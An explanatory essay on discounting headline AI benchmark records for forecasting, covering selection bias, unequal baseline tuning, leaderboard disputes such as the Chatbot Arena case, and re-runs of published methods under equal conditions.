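# How forecasters should discount headline state-of-the-art claims in AI

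## What a state-of-the-art claim says and what a forecaster needs from it

AI researchers compare their systems on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions with an answer key, or a few hundred faults in real software, where a repair counts if the program then passes its tests. A state-of-the-art (SOTA) claim is a statement that a system has the best result so far on some benchmark. In their 2021 review *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues trace benchmarking to the 1980s, when a shared repository of datasets and a series of US government challenges made it popular. Most empirical papers in machine learning now use it.

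Forecasters rely on state-of-the-art claims because they can plot, extrapolate and later check a dated score. But a score depends on a long series of choices, few of which fit in a headline.

### An invented announcement

Suppose a paper reports that "Model X sets a record of 80% on test Y, up from 70%", and test Y consists of 500 software faults. The 70% is the score of a baseline, the older or rival method that X beat. Each model ran in a harness, which is software that supplied the prompts and tools, kept a memory of earlier steps and set the number of attempts. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score always measures the model and its harness together. X also used test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer rather than to train. Somebody probably also tuned the system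 before the final run by searching for the settings that gave the best score.

The headline doesn't show which tasks X attempted, and labs sometimes run only part of a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software faults, but according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them, and OpenAI reported on 477 from its o3-mini model onward. If X's 80% means 382 repairs out of 477, its score on all 500 would be between 76.4% and 81%, depending on the 23 missing tasks.

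The number of attempts can matter more. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, where a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, where all k must succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. A model with a 55% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would score about 80% on pass@2 and about 30% on pass^2. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain from a second attempt is smaller than this. A larger compute budget can also raise the score, because the model may finish tasks it would otherwise abandon.

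A forecaster also needs to know who ran the test and how they got the rival's score. X's developer may have re-run the baseline with the same harness and budget as X, or it may have copied the 70% from the rival's announcement a year earlier.

Readers often cannot look these things up. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results. Of the entries, each covering one model on one metric of one benchmark, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Eight included re-runs of rival models under one setup, and four stated more than one training run. (Language models coded the reports, and a script checked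 every quotation.) *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot audit of twelve benchmark papers, found that none of those introducing agent benchmarks reported cost or fully specified a harness.

These are all counts of missing information, and a poorly documented score can still be correct. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the research group Epoch AI compared developers' own scores with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely. Missing details are a good reason to widen the error bars around 80%, but on their own they are a weak reason to lower the estimate.

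### Four questions and three discounts

Even if all the missing details were known, the right correction to the 80% would still depend on which of at least four things the forecaster wants to know.

A forecaster may need to know what X can do at its best. Getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools and settings, is called elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably employ, and calling the result a lower bound if the score is still rising at the largest budget tried. The forecaster can then correct the reported score with a level discount, which is the reported score minus the score they would expect under the conditions in question. Suppose X's reported score is 80%. If three of those points came from answers X had seen in training, the discount would be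 3 points and the better estimate 77%. If the testers had used a bare harness and a small budget, and X could reach 86% with a good setup, the discount would be −6 points.

The right discount can be negative, because a headline score can understate what a model can do. OpenAI cites a British government test of hacking skills in which a budget ten times larger improved performance by up to 59%. The company has a stake in this, since it sells models and asks evaluators to test them at least once in its own harness, Codex. But government evaluators, who have no model to sell, make much the same point. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of such evaluators, warns that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one.

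A forecaster may care instead about whether X beats its rival under equal conditions. That takes a like-for-like comparison, in which both systems have the same tasks, harness, compute and tuning effort. The comparison discount is the share of the reported lead that disappears in such a comparison:

comparison discount = 1 − (like-for-like lead ÷ reported lead)

Suppose X scores 80% and the baseline scores 70%. When the baseline gets X's harness and as much tuning as X had, it rises to 76%, while X stays at 80%. The lead shrinks from ten points to four, so the comparison discount is 60%. The level discount on X is zero because its 80% score was correct. The comparison discount is negative if equal conditions widen the lead, and exceeds 100% if they put the baseline ahead.

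"Equal conditions" are hard to define because a harness that suits one model may hold back another. NAAIMES requires identical scoring in every case, but how far it standardises prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* suggests comparing models on a standard harness but using the leading commercial products to find the frontier of capability. It also warns that a custom harness for each model encourages tuning to the test. A like-for-like lead is therefore a lead in a particular harness or set of harnesses, and a forecaster should record which.

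Even a fair comparison between two complete systems does not show whether a new technique made the difference. Türkoğlu counted 73 claims of a new architecture or training method and found a controlled comparison, with and without the new part, for 19 of them.

A field's measured progress equals its true progress plus any change in how much its records are overstated. If every record in a series were five points too high, the trend line would be too high but its slope would be correct. A forecaster therefore needs the trend discount, the correction to a measured rate of progress, only when the overstatement changes over time. Suppose the records on test Y in three successive years were 60%, 70% and 80%, with overstatements of two, four and six points. The true scores would then be 58%, 66% and 74%, so the field would be gaining eight points a year rather than the measured ten.

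A distortion might shift when a developer changes its test setup. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* lists changes that Anthropic made to its SWE-bench Verified runs over successive releases. Anthropic dropped a planning tool, turned the model's step-by-step reasoning off and later on again, and averaged over 5 trials, then 25, then 5. Changing the tools or the reasoning can move the expected score, while changing the number of trials affects only the noise in the average. Even with a constant setup, percentage points are an awkward measure of the speed of progress, because the step from 70% to 80% may not be as large an advance as the step from 60% to 70%. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues for more natural units, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time.

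Finally, the forecaster may want to know what the score implies for real work. The three discounts all correct points, or rates of points, on test Y, while this question is about outcomes such as hours saved or jobs finished without help. The forecaster still applies a level discount first, to bring the score down (or up) to the conditions of ordinary use, and then has to convert the adjusted score into those outcomes using evidence from outside the benchmark. The Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on testing, gives the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be good enough to assist a person but inadequate to work alone. Much depends on whether it fails on the same recognisable tasks every time or on different ones from run to run, which average accuracy doesn't show. A benchmark can also stop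 reflecting the work it was meant to represent. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting the score because gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

### How a record can mislead

The most complete list of ways a reported score can go wrong is by Leech and co-authors, who published it in 2024 and have since extended it to 44 practices. They call these "questionable research practices", a psychology term for conduct that is bad but not fraudulent, and sort most of them into three groups.

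Contamination is any influence of test questions or answers on the model being tested. A crude form is training on web pages that reproduce the test, and a subtler one is reusing settings that someone else tuned on it. Cherrypicking means running several tests or configurations and reporting the flattering ones. Misreporting covers errors and misleading presentation, from missing error bars to broad claims about "reasoning" based on one narrow benchmark. A few other practices, called amplifiers, do harm by making the rest more effective, such as using a benchmark whose answer key has known mistakes. The paper classes a further group, such as withholding a run's settings, as obstacles to reproduction that keep outsiders from finding the other problems.

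Some of these practices have names that recur throughout the literature:

- Nerfing a baseline means weakening it, as when a team tries 200 settings for X and leaves the rival on its defaults.
- Hacking a shared setting means choosing it after seeing the results. The team tries five prompts on both models and publishes the one under which X leads by most.
- In subset hacking the choice falls on the tasks: X trails on test Y as a whole but leads on 120 of the 500 faults, and the announcement covers those 120.
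- Harness hacking is the same trick with harnesses, where the team runs three and reports whichever favours X.
- A single-run score gives no idea of the spread. X reached 80% once, and four more runs might have given 75%, 78%, 77% and 76%.
- The file drawer is where unfavourable results go. X took eight benchmarks, set records on two, and nobody outside the company hears about the other six.

A forecaster needs to know which number each practice changes. Nerfing lowers the rival's 70% but doesn't affect the 80%, so it calls for a comparison discount but no level discount. A lucky run raises the 80%. Contamination does too, but much of the lead may survive if the rival was trained on the same web pages. The file drawer changes neither number, but it does change how much we can infer about X in general from two records.

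This appears to conflict with the advice on elicitation. Testing X at its best requires trying ten harnesses and keeping the best one, which also looks a lot like harness hacking. The difference is which tasks guide the choice. NAAIMES tells evaluators to tune on one part of the benchmark and report results on another, unseen part, and it lists failing to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Holding out tasks this way makes the final score less precise. As a starting point, the guide reserves 20–30% of the tasks for that score, which would be 100 to 150 tasks on test Y. With 100 tasks, the standard error of an 80% score is 4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for all 500.

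Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from across machine learning and divided the failures they found into two kinds. Failures of internal validity arise within a single benchmark: different implementations of supposedly the same method, errors in the test set, overfitting from repeated use of the test set, and comparison with weak or poorly tuned baselines. Failures of external validity concern whether progress on a benchmark carries over to other problems. Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, were no more likely to do well on a set of chest X-rays. In another case, image classifiers that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs were detecting the chest drains doctors had already inserted to treat them.

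Most of what Leech and co-authors describe would count as internal failures in this scheme, and these are the source of level and comparison discounts. External failures bear on the question about real work, and even careful re-running of test Y will not expose them. The 2021 review predates today's agents, so it has no separate categories for harnesses or test-time compute. It does report that, despite textbook warnings against repeatedly using a test set, studies of several popular benchmarks found little or no overfitting after as much as a decade of reuse, at least in classification. A plausible mechanism for inflated scores is therefore not enough to show that scores are inflated.

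Leech and co-authors list 44 practices that could make a reported result partly spurious. They do not claim that most performance is spurious, and they don't estimate how common the practices are or how much each one adds to reported performance. Forecasters therefore can't calculate a discount by counting how many of the 44 might apply.

Reading papers more closely only helps so far. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten examined ten highly cited computer-vision papers from 2016 to 2020 and found that none gave a measure of uncertainty for its results. This was a small sample with one reader, but it is more telling that he left cherry-picking out of the survey because it is hard to detect in a finished publication.

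Leech and co-authors offer two reasons to expect errors in one direction. The first is that researchers evaluate the methods they design, and journals and conferences seldom accept a paper reporting that the new method lost. Trosten adds that a win on the standard benchmarks nearly guarantees publication, regardless of the work's novelty. The second reason is that AI research has become an industry that keeps the outward forms of science while also building and marketing products. A model trained on the test is useless to a scientist, but a company may want one if the training improves the product or draws attention. Leech and co-authors see nothing inherently wrong with that, but they object to presenting the resulting score as a scientific finding.

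Much of the variation has more ordinary causes. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes the weeks before a launch, when three of ten planned trials fail for technical reasons, everyone else is ready to release, and the company reports an average over five trials. Such accidents make the 80% noisier but don't push it up.

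## Why the best of many results is too high: the statistics of selection

Accidental noise does little harm to a single result, but it tends to inflate the reported score when someone picks the highest of several. That score is usually the highest partly because of skill and partly because of luck, and the luck won't carry over to a new test. Statisticians call this upward error selection bias, or the winner's curse. Its size depends on how noisy each score is, how many candidates there were and how much they really differed.

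### The noise in one score

Think of test Y's 500 software faults as a sample from a much larger pool of similar faults. If X can repair a share p of the pool, its result on each task is like the toss of a weighted coin, with variance p(1 − p). Its average over n tasks then has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a score of 80% on 500 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or 1.8 percentage points. For a score of 30% on 30 tasks, it is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30), or 8.4 points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true success rate, so a reported 30% on 30 tasks is compatible with a true success rate from about 13% to 47%.

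The formula covers the luck of which tasks were chosen for the test and the model's inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Averaging many runs over the same 500 tasks reduces only the inconsistency. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, so its result is too small if many of the faults come from the same few programs. It leaves out random variation between training runs, which matters a good deal in tests of reasoning.

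A lead can be less noisy than two separate error bars suggest, because both models face the same tasks and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. If each score has a standard error of s and their errors have correlation r, the standard error of the lead is s√(2(1 − r)). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, put r at about 0.5 for models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. When r is 0.5, the lead's standard error is s, the same as for a single score. On test Y, a ten-point lead would then be more than five standard errors, and a one-point lead about half a standard error.

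### The best of N variants

Suppose a developer trains N variants of X, scores each of them once and announces the best. The variants' true skills have an average μ and a standard deviation t. Each score adds an independent error with standard deviation s, and both skills and errors follow a bell curve. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the highest will on average be

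μ + m√(s² + t²)

Here m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50, so each extra variant adds less than the one before.

Noise makes up s² of the total variance s² + t². On average, then, a share s² ÷ (s² + t²) of any variant's distance from μ is luck, and the rest is skill. Applying those shares to the winner gives

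luck in the winner's score = m × s² ÷ √(s² + t²)

winner's real advantage over the average variant = m × t² ÷ √(s² + t²)

With 20 variants and test Y's standard error of 1.8 points, the split looks like this:

| True spread of the variants (t) | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 1.8 points | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
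| 3.6 points | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

If all 20 variants are equally good, the developer has not found a better model, and the winner's entire lead will vanish on new tasks. If the variants differ in quality, testing 20 of them is a sensible way to find a better one, and the larger the differences, the more trustworthy the winner's score. A long search is therefore weak evidence of an inflated score unless one also knows something about t.

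Treating the variants' errors as independent makes the table's estimates of luck too high, because all the variants face the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises every variant's score, so only the errors that variants don't share can affect which one wins. If the variants' errors have correlation r, the s in the formula shrinks to s√(1 − r). Across 12 families of related models, Yang and Chen found a typical r of 0.71, which would cut the luck in the table's first row from 3.4 points to 1.8. But r is hard to estimate. For one family of fine-tuned models, they got 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled one exam by whole subjects, which would put the luck at 2.5 points and 1 point, respectively.

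### Shrinking the estimate

Decision analysts face the same problem when choosing between projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest case, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate is unbiased with a standard error of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler also simulated options that differ in value and found that disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, which is the effect of t in the table above. A correction they published in 2007 changed some of the numbers but not this finding.

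Their remedy is to pull each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the simplest version,

best estimate = μ + (t² ÷ (s² + t²)) × (score − μ)

where μ is now the forecaster's prior expectation and t is the uncertainty around it. Suppose a forecaster had expected a model like X to reach 75% on test Y, give or take 3 points. The weight on the new evidence is 9 ÷ (3.24 + 9), or 0.74, so a reported 80% becomes 78.7% and the level discount is 1.3 points. On a 30-task test the same reasoning bites much harder. If the forecaster expected 30%, give or take 5 points, a reported 45% becomes about 34%.

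This formula doesn't include the number of variants, so a forecaster who knew the average and spread of the developer's variants should shrink a given score by the same amount whether it was the best of two or the best of fifty. But outsiders usually see only the winning score and have to guess the average from it. The number of attempts then matters a lot, because the best of fifty is probably further above the average variant than the best of two.

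How much to shrink a reported score depends on the prior. A forecaster who expected 60%, give or take 3 points, would shrink a reported 80% to 75%. But on a 500-task test, that 20-point gap is 11 standard errors, so sampling luck can't plausibly explain it. Either something else is wrong with the score, such as contamination, or the forecaster's prior was too low and too narrow. A forecaster who shrinks scores toward a narrow, outdated prior will mistake real jumps in capability for luck.

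### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 50 points above another wins about 57% of the contests between them, and a model rated 100 points above wins about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers could test model variants privately on the Arena and publish only the result they preferred. The study combined records of 2 million contests and covered 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected about 5,900 contests between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models who had made them. From the answers, they identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. According to the conference version's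 abstract, one developer tested 27 variants and then made one public, in second place. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena.

Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulating a developer who publishes the best of several variants with an average rating of 1200. The revised paper's summary box puts the boost at about 100 points from 10 variants, but its main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points from 20. The smaller figure is the better one to use because it fits the appendix's equations with a true spread of 20 points. The larger figure looks like a leftover from an earlier version, and it would require the 10 variants' measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points.

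In a trial on the live site, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of roughly 20 points either side, so the two overlap heavily. If those are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is little more than one standard error of the difference, which is ordinary noise. The trial shows how a developer could gain a few places by submitting the same model twice, but two scores are too few to estimate the average gain. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, a wider gap that may reflect a real difference between them, though this is also a single pair.

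LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that the boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it falls to zero as new users vote. LMArena objects that the boost simulated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread. It also disputes the charge of secret favouritism, on the grounds that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and any developer may submit variants if there is capacity.

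The formula for selection bias shows where the two sides disagree. In Singh and colleagues' appendix, a rating based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347 ÷ √n, so s is 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. With 50 identical variants, t is zero and m is 2.25, so luck adds 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points, to the winner's rating, which is close to LMArena's figure of 11. The appendix gives 18 for the same case because it uses a rougher approximation for m. The two sides therefore differ little on s.

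Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about whether the gain from t, the true spread among variants, counts as bias. If t is 20 points for the 50 variants, the published rating will be about 47 points above the average variant, with 43 of those points real and 4 due to luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole boost as bias, because a rival with one submission gets none of it. In another of their simulations, this kind of boost lifts a weaker family of models above a stronger one. LMArena counts only the luck as bias, and thinks it is good if the Arena helps developers find their best model.

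LMArena's way of counting is right for a forecaster who wants to know how the published model itself performs on the Arena. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes, the level discount would be about 13 points if the variants were identical and 4 if their true spread was 20. Meta's variants were presumably not identical, since it tested them separately, but nobody outside Meta knows their spread. A forecaster who wants to compare two companies' typical models has reason to discount the lead by much more, because one company's score is the best of many and the other's may not be.

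The real part of the boost is also specific to winning votes on the Arena. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. As the share from the Arena increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and isn't representative of the Arena. That is a good reason not to treat the gain as a gain in Arena rating, but the contrast with MMLU still suggests that a model can improve at this kind of test without improving generally.

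New votes reduce the luck in the winner's rating because they had no part in choosing the winner. A rating inflated by 14 points of luck after 3,000 votes would be inflated by 7 after another 3,000, and by under 4 after 12,000 in total. LMArena has said that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it will mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. A fixed benchmark gets no new votes, so the winning score stays inflated until somebody tests the model on new tasks.

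### How much selection adds on real leaderboards

When a leaderboard publishes results for each task, outsiders can estimate the luck in the top score without guessing s and t. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, did this for 14 benchmarks. For each one, they re-ranked all the models on a random subset of the tasks and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this thousands of times, averaged the excess, and scaled it down to the noise level of the full benchmark.

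The SWE-bench Verified snapshot had 173 entries, with two leaders tied at 79.2%. The correction lowered their score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The best-of-N formula would have given a correction of nearly 5 points if all 173 entries had been equally good and had independent errors. The actual correction was smaller because most entries were too weak to win by luck, and all of them faced the same tasks, so their errors were not independent.

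Across the 14 benchmarks the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeded one point on seven. The two largest corrections were on tests with only 50 tasks. Under Xu and colleagues' approximation, halving the luck takes about four times as many tasks. They checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 after it. (Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so these errors are larger than those on the full leaderboards.)

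These corrections cover luck among the visible entries. A developer who discarded twenty variants before submitting one has added selection that Xu and colleagues' method can't detect. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden variants there could have been before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. One top-ranked model on the Open LLM Leaderboard led its comparator by 2.61 standard errors. Luck alone would produce such a lead about once in 220 attempts, so the limit at the usual 5% significance level is 11 variants if nothing is known about how similar they were. Assuming that they were about as similar as related public models raises the limit to between 13 and 17. Allowing for errors in the other inputs lowers it to seven or eight. Another model's lead, of 3.01 standard errors, remained significant with a hypothetical 27 variants under the same assumption about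 similarity.

Most leads between neighbours on a leaderboard are too small for hidden variants to matter. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models from different developers, and 391 of the leads failed an ordinary significance test before any correction for selection. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group whose order the test can't settle. In 2025 the record there rose 13 times, and seven of the gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven gains may still have been real, because the records they beat had probably benefited from luck as well. (How such errors affect a series of records is a question for trend lines.)

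*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, resampled prompts in data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The listed winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, and the researchers had to list between 8 and 35 models to be 95% sure of including the best one. Rankings based on votes can be just as fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model leads Chatbot Arena.

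A leaderboard can rank the wrong model first without badly inflating the top score. If 20 models are within a point of each other, the listed leader will often be the wrong one, but a forecaster who takes its score as the state of the art will be off by very little. The forecaster then has strong reason to doubt that a particular model is the best, but may have almost no reason to doubt that the best models now score about 78%.

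Some leaderboards do distinguish their top systems from the rest. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports on two public rankings of search systems, one of which, the document ranking, uses 5,793 test queries. In 1,000 resamplings, the top system on each ranking never fell below third place.

### Using the same test again and again

So far the developer has fixed the variants in advance and then picked one. In practice developers look at a score, change the system and try again, so the system is gradually fitted to the test. As an extreme example, suppose a developer submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined answers will get about 64% on this test, although they started as random guesses and the same method would get 50% on new questions.

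Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals less information. A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, so the organiser announces a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old record. With a margin of one point, there can be at most 100 announcements between 0% and 100%, however many systems people submit. In the example above, most of the random answer sets would get no new score back, so the cheat would no longer know which ones to reverse.

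The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a bound on the error in the announced record. Leaving out constants, the bound is the cube root of log(kn) ÷ n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. The number of submissions matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 500 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the bound from about 28 percentage points to 31. Bounds this large are useless to a forecaster. The bound covers the worst case, and it becomes informative only for very large tests. With a million questions and 1,000 submissions, it is under 3 points.

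The Ladder also works only if the organiser keeps the answers secret. Anyone who can download a benchmark and run its scoring program can get an exact score after every change, whatever rule the organiser has for announcing scores. The studies that Liao and colleagues reviewed found little sign that developers' repeated use of benchmarks had inflated scores in classification. The most direct check is to write a new test set for an old benchmark and see how far the scores fall.

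## Re-running published methods under equal conditions

Testing on new tasks would show how much of X's 80% was luck, but not whether the baseline's 70% was a fair score, because a badly set-up baseline does badly on new tasks too. Checking that requires re-running both methods under equal conditions. Researchers have done this in many parts of machine learning, and most of the reported lead has usually disappeared, though how much survives can depend on which conditions they held equal.

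### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Anyone who trains a model has to choose settings first. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each training step. Training is slow if the rate is too low and fails if it is too high. The best value differs from method to method, so each method needs its own tuning.

Suppose one in five settings gives the baseline 80% on test Y and the rest give it 70%, while X gets 76% with any setting. If a researcher tries n settings at random and keeps the best, the baseline will score 80 − 10 × 0.8ⁿ percent on average.

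| Settings tried for each method | Baseline's expected best | X's expected best | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 76 | X by 4.0 |
| 4 | 75.9 | 76 | X by 0.1 |
| 5 | 76.7 | 76 | Baseline by 0.7 |
| 20 | 79.9 | 76 | Baseline by 3.9 |

Dodge and co-authors proposed in 2019 that papers publish this curve, the expected best score against the number of trials, instead of a single best score. Computing it takes no extra experiments. If a share F of the settings scored v or less, then n random picks all score v or less with probability Fⁿ, and the expected maximum follows from that. When two curves cross, as they do here between four and five trials, which method is better depends on the trial budget.

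Unequal tuning budgets distort comparisons more. If a team renamed the baseline, then tried 20 settings for the renamed copy and only one for the original, it would report an average gain of almost eight points, even though the two methods are identical. The copy's score would hold up on new tasks because a good learning rate does produce a better model. But the method contributed none of the gain, so the comparison discount would be 100%.

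Tuning on the test questions inflates scores, but it may hardly affect how models rank. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) tuned every model that way on two small classification datasets and three language tasks, and the ranking hardly changed.

Research on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular job, provides an example of unequal tuning. The standard method that uses less computing power is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. Researchers have published many variants. The PiSSA paper reported a gain of about 10% in accuracy on a set of school maths problems, the DoRA paper a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions, and the LoFT paper a further 40% over DoRA. But *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked 64 papers on such variants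 and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate.

Lee and colleagues ran nine variants alongside plain LoRA, trying up to 16 learning rates for each. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. The team also tested four of the variants on three larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, where the best and worst methods differed by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

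Their results for one of these models, Gemma-3-1B, show that either method can win depending on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00002, PiSSA scored 13.7% on maths problems and LoRA 9.1%. At 0.0011, PiSSA scored 15.5% and LoRA 19.8%. With the best rate for each, PiSSA scored 20.7% and LoRA 20.5%, a difference well within the noise between training runs. Applying Dodge and co-authors' calculation to the twelve published learning rates gives PiSSA an expected lead of 1.8 points after one random trial, 1.1 after three and 0.6 after six. A team that tuned PiSSA fully and ran LoRA once at a random rate would report a lead of about eight points.

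Using the same learning rate for both methods is unfair because any shared rate will suit one better than the other. Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA starts training where the error surface is roughly ten times more sharply curved, so it needs steps roughly ten times smaller.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports the same pattern. At a very low learning rate, the variant LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by 64.1% to 52.8%. With better settings that advantage disappeared, and plain LoRA reached a higher peak than most variants. A few variants may still be better than plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues mention one they didn't test, LoRA-One, whose developers searched over learning rates and reported a gain of about 2%.

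### Old methods that caught up

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic program to tune several designs for predicting the next word of a text, all equally thoroughly. Newer designs had been setting records against the LSTM, a network from the 1990s that reads one word at a time. After the equal tuning, the standard LSTM beat them and set new records on two benchmark text collections.

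The comparison discount on the newer designs was therefore more than 100%, meaning that their reported lead over the LSTM became a deficit. But a forecaster who also lowered their estimate of the best achievable score would have been wrong, because that score was better than the published record. Within a few years the Transformer, which also dates from 2017, had displaced both the LSTM and the newer designs.

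Researchers found something similar in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and one to tell them from real ones. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared the leading versions in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017) and found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. None consistently beat the original "non-saturating" GAN. The same group extended the work to other GAN design choices in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018).

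Later comparisons did find differences between GANs. *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library that can reproduce 30 published GANs, included a large comparison in which StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN. Since then, most image generation has moved to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. As with the LSTM, the equal-tuning study was a good guide to the methods it covered but didn't help predict what would replace them.

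Ferrari Dacrema and co-authors found in 2019 that simpler methods could often outperform six of the seven neural networks they managed to reproduce for recommending products or films. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result along with others from the sciences, including one in which none of seven deep-learning models beat simple baselines at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes.

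Ellington and colleagues also tried to automate the check. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method, and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write a baseline for each. The program had 30 minutes, no graphics card and no pretrained models. They measured its strength as

(baseline − trivial score) ÷ (published score − trivial score)

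where the trivial score comes from a rule such as always guessing the most common answer. The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method.

If guessing scores 50% and the published method 80%, a strength of 95.5% means that the baseline scores 78.7%. That reflects poorly on the deep-learning method if its paper compared it only with guessing. But if earlier methods had already reached 79%, the baseline would not reduce the new method's one-point lead, so the strength figure is not a comparison discount. The baselines also weren't always simple, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural-network library. On six tasks they recovered less than half of the published gain, so deep learning may well have been worth using there.

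### When two runs of one method disagree

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, found that seeds, settings and differences between code libraries could make published baselines hard to reproduce.

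The most surprising of those results, described in *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), is that ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five, could look like two different algorithms. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of two groups of five has a standard error of 0.63σ, so two identical methods will differ by more than that about a third of the time. Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did all the papers they reviewed.

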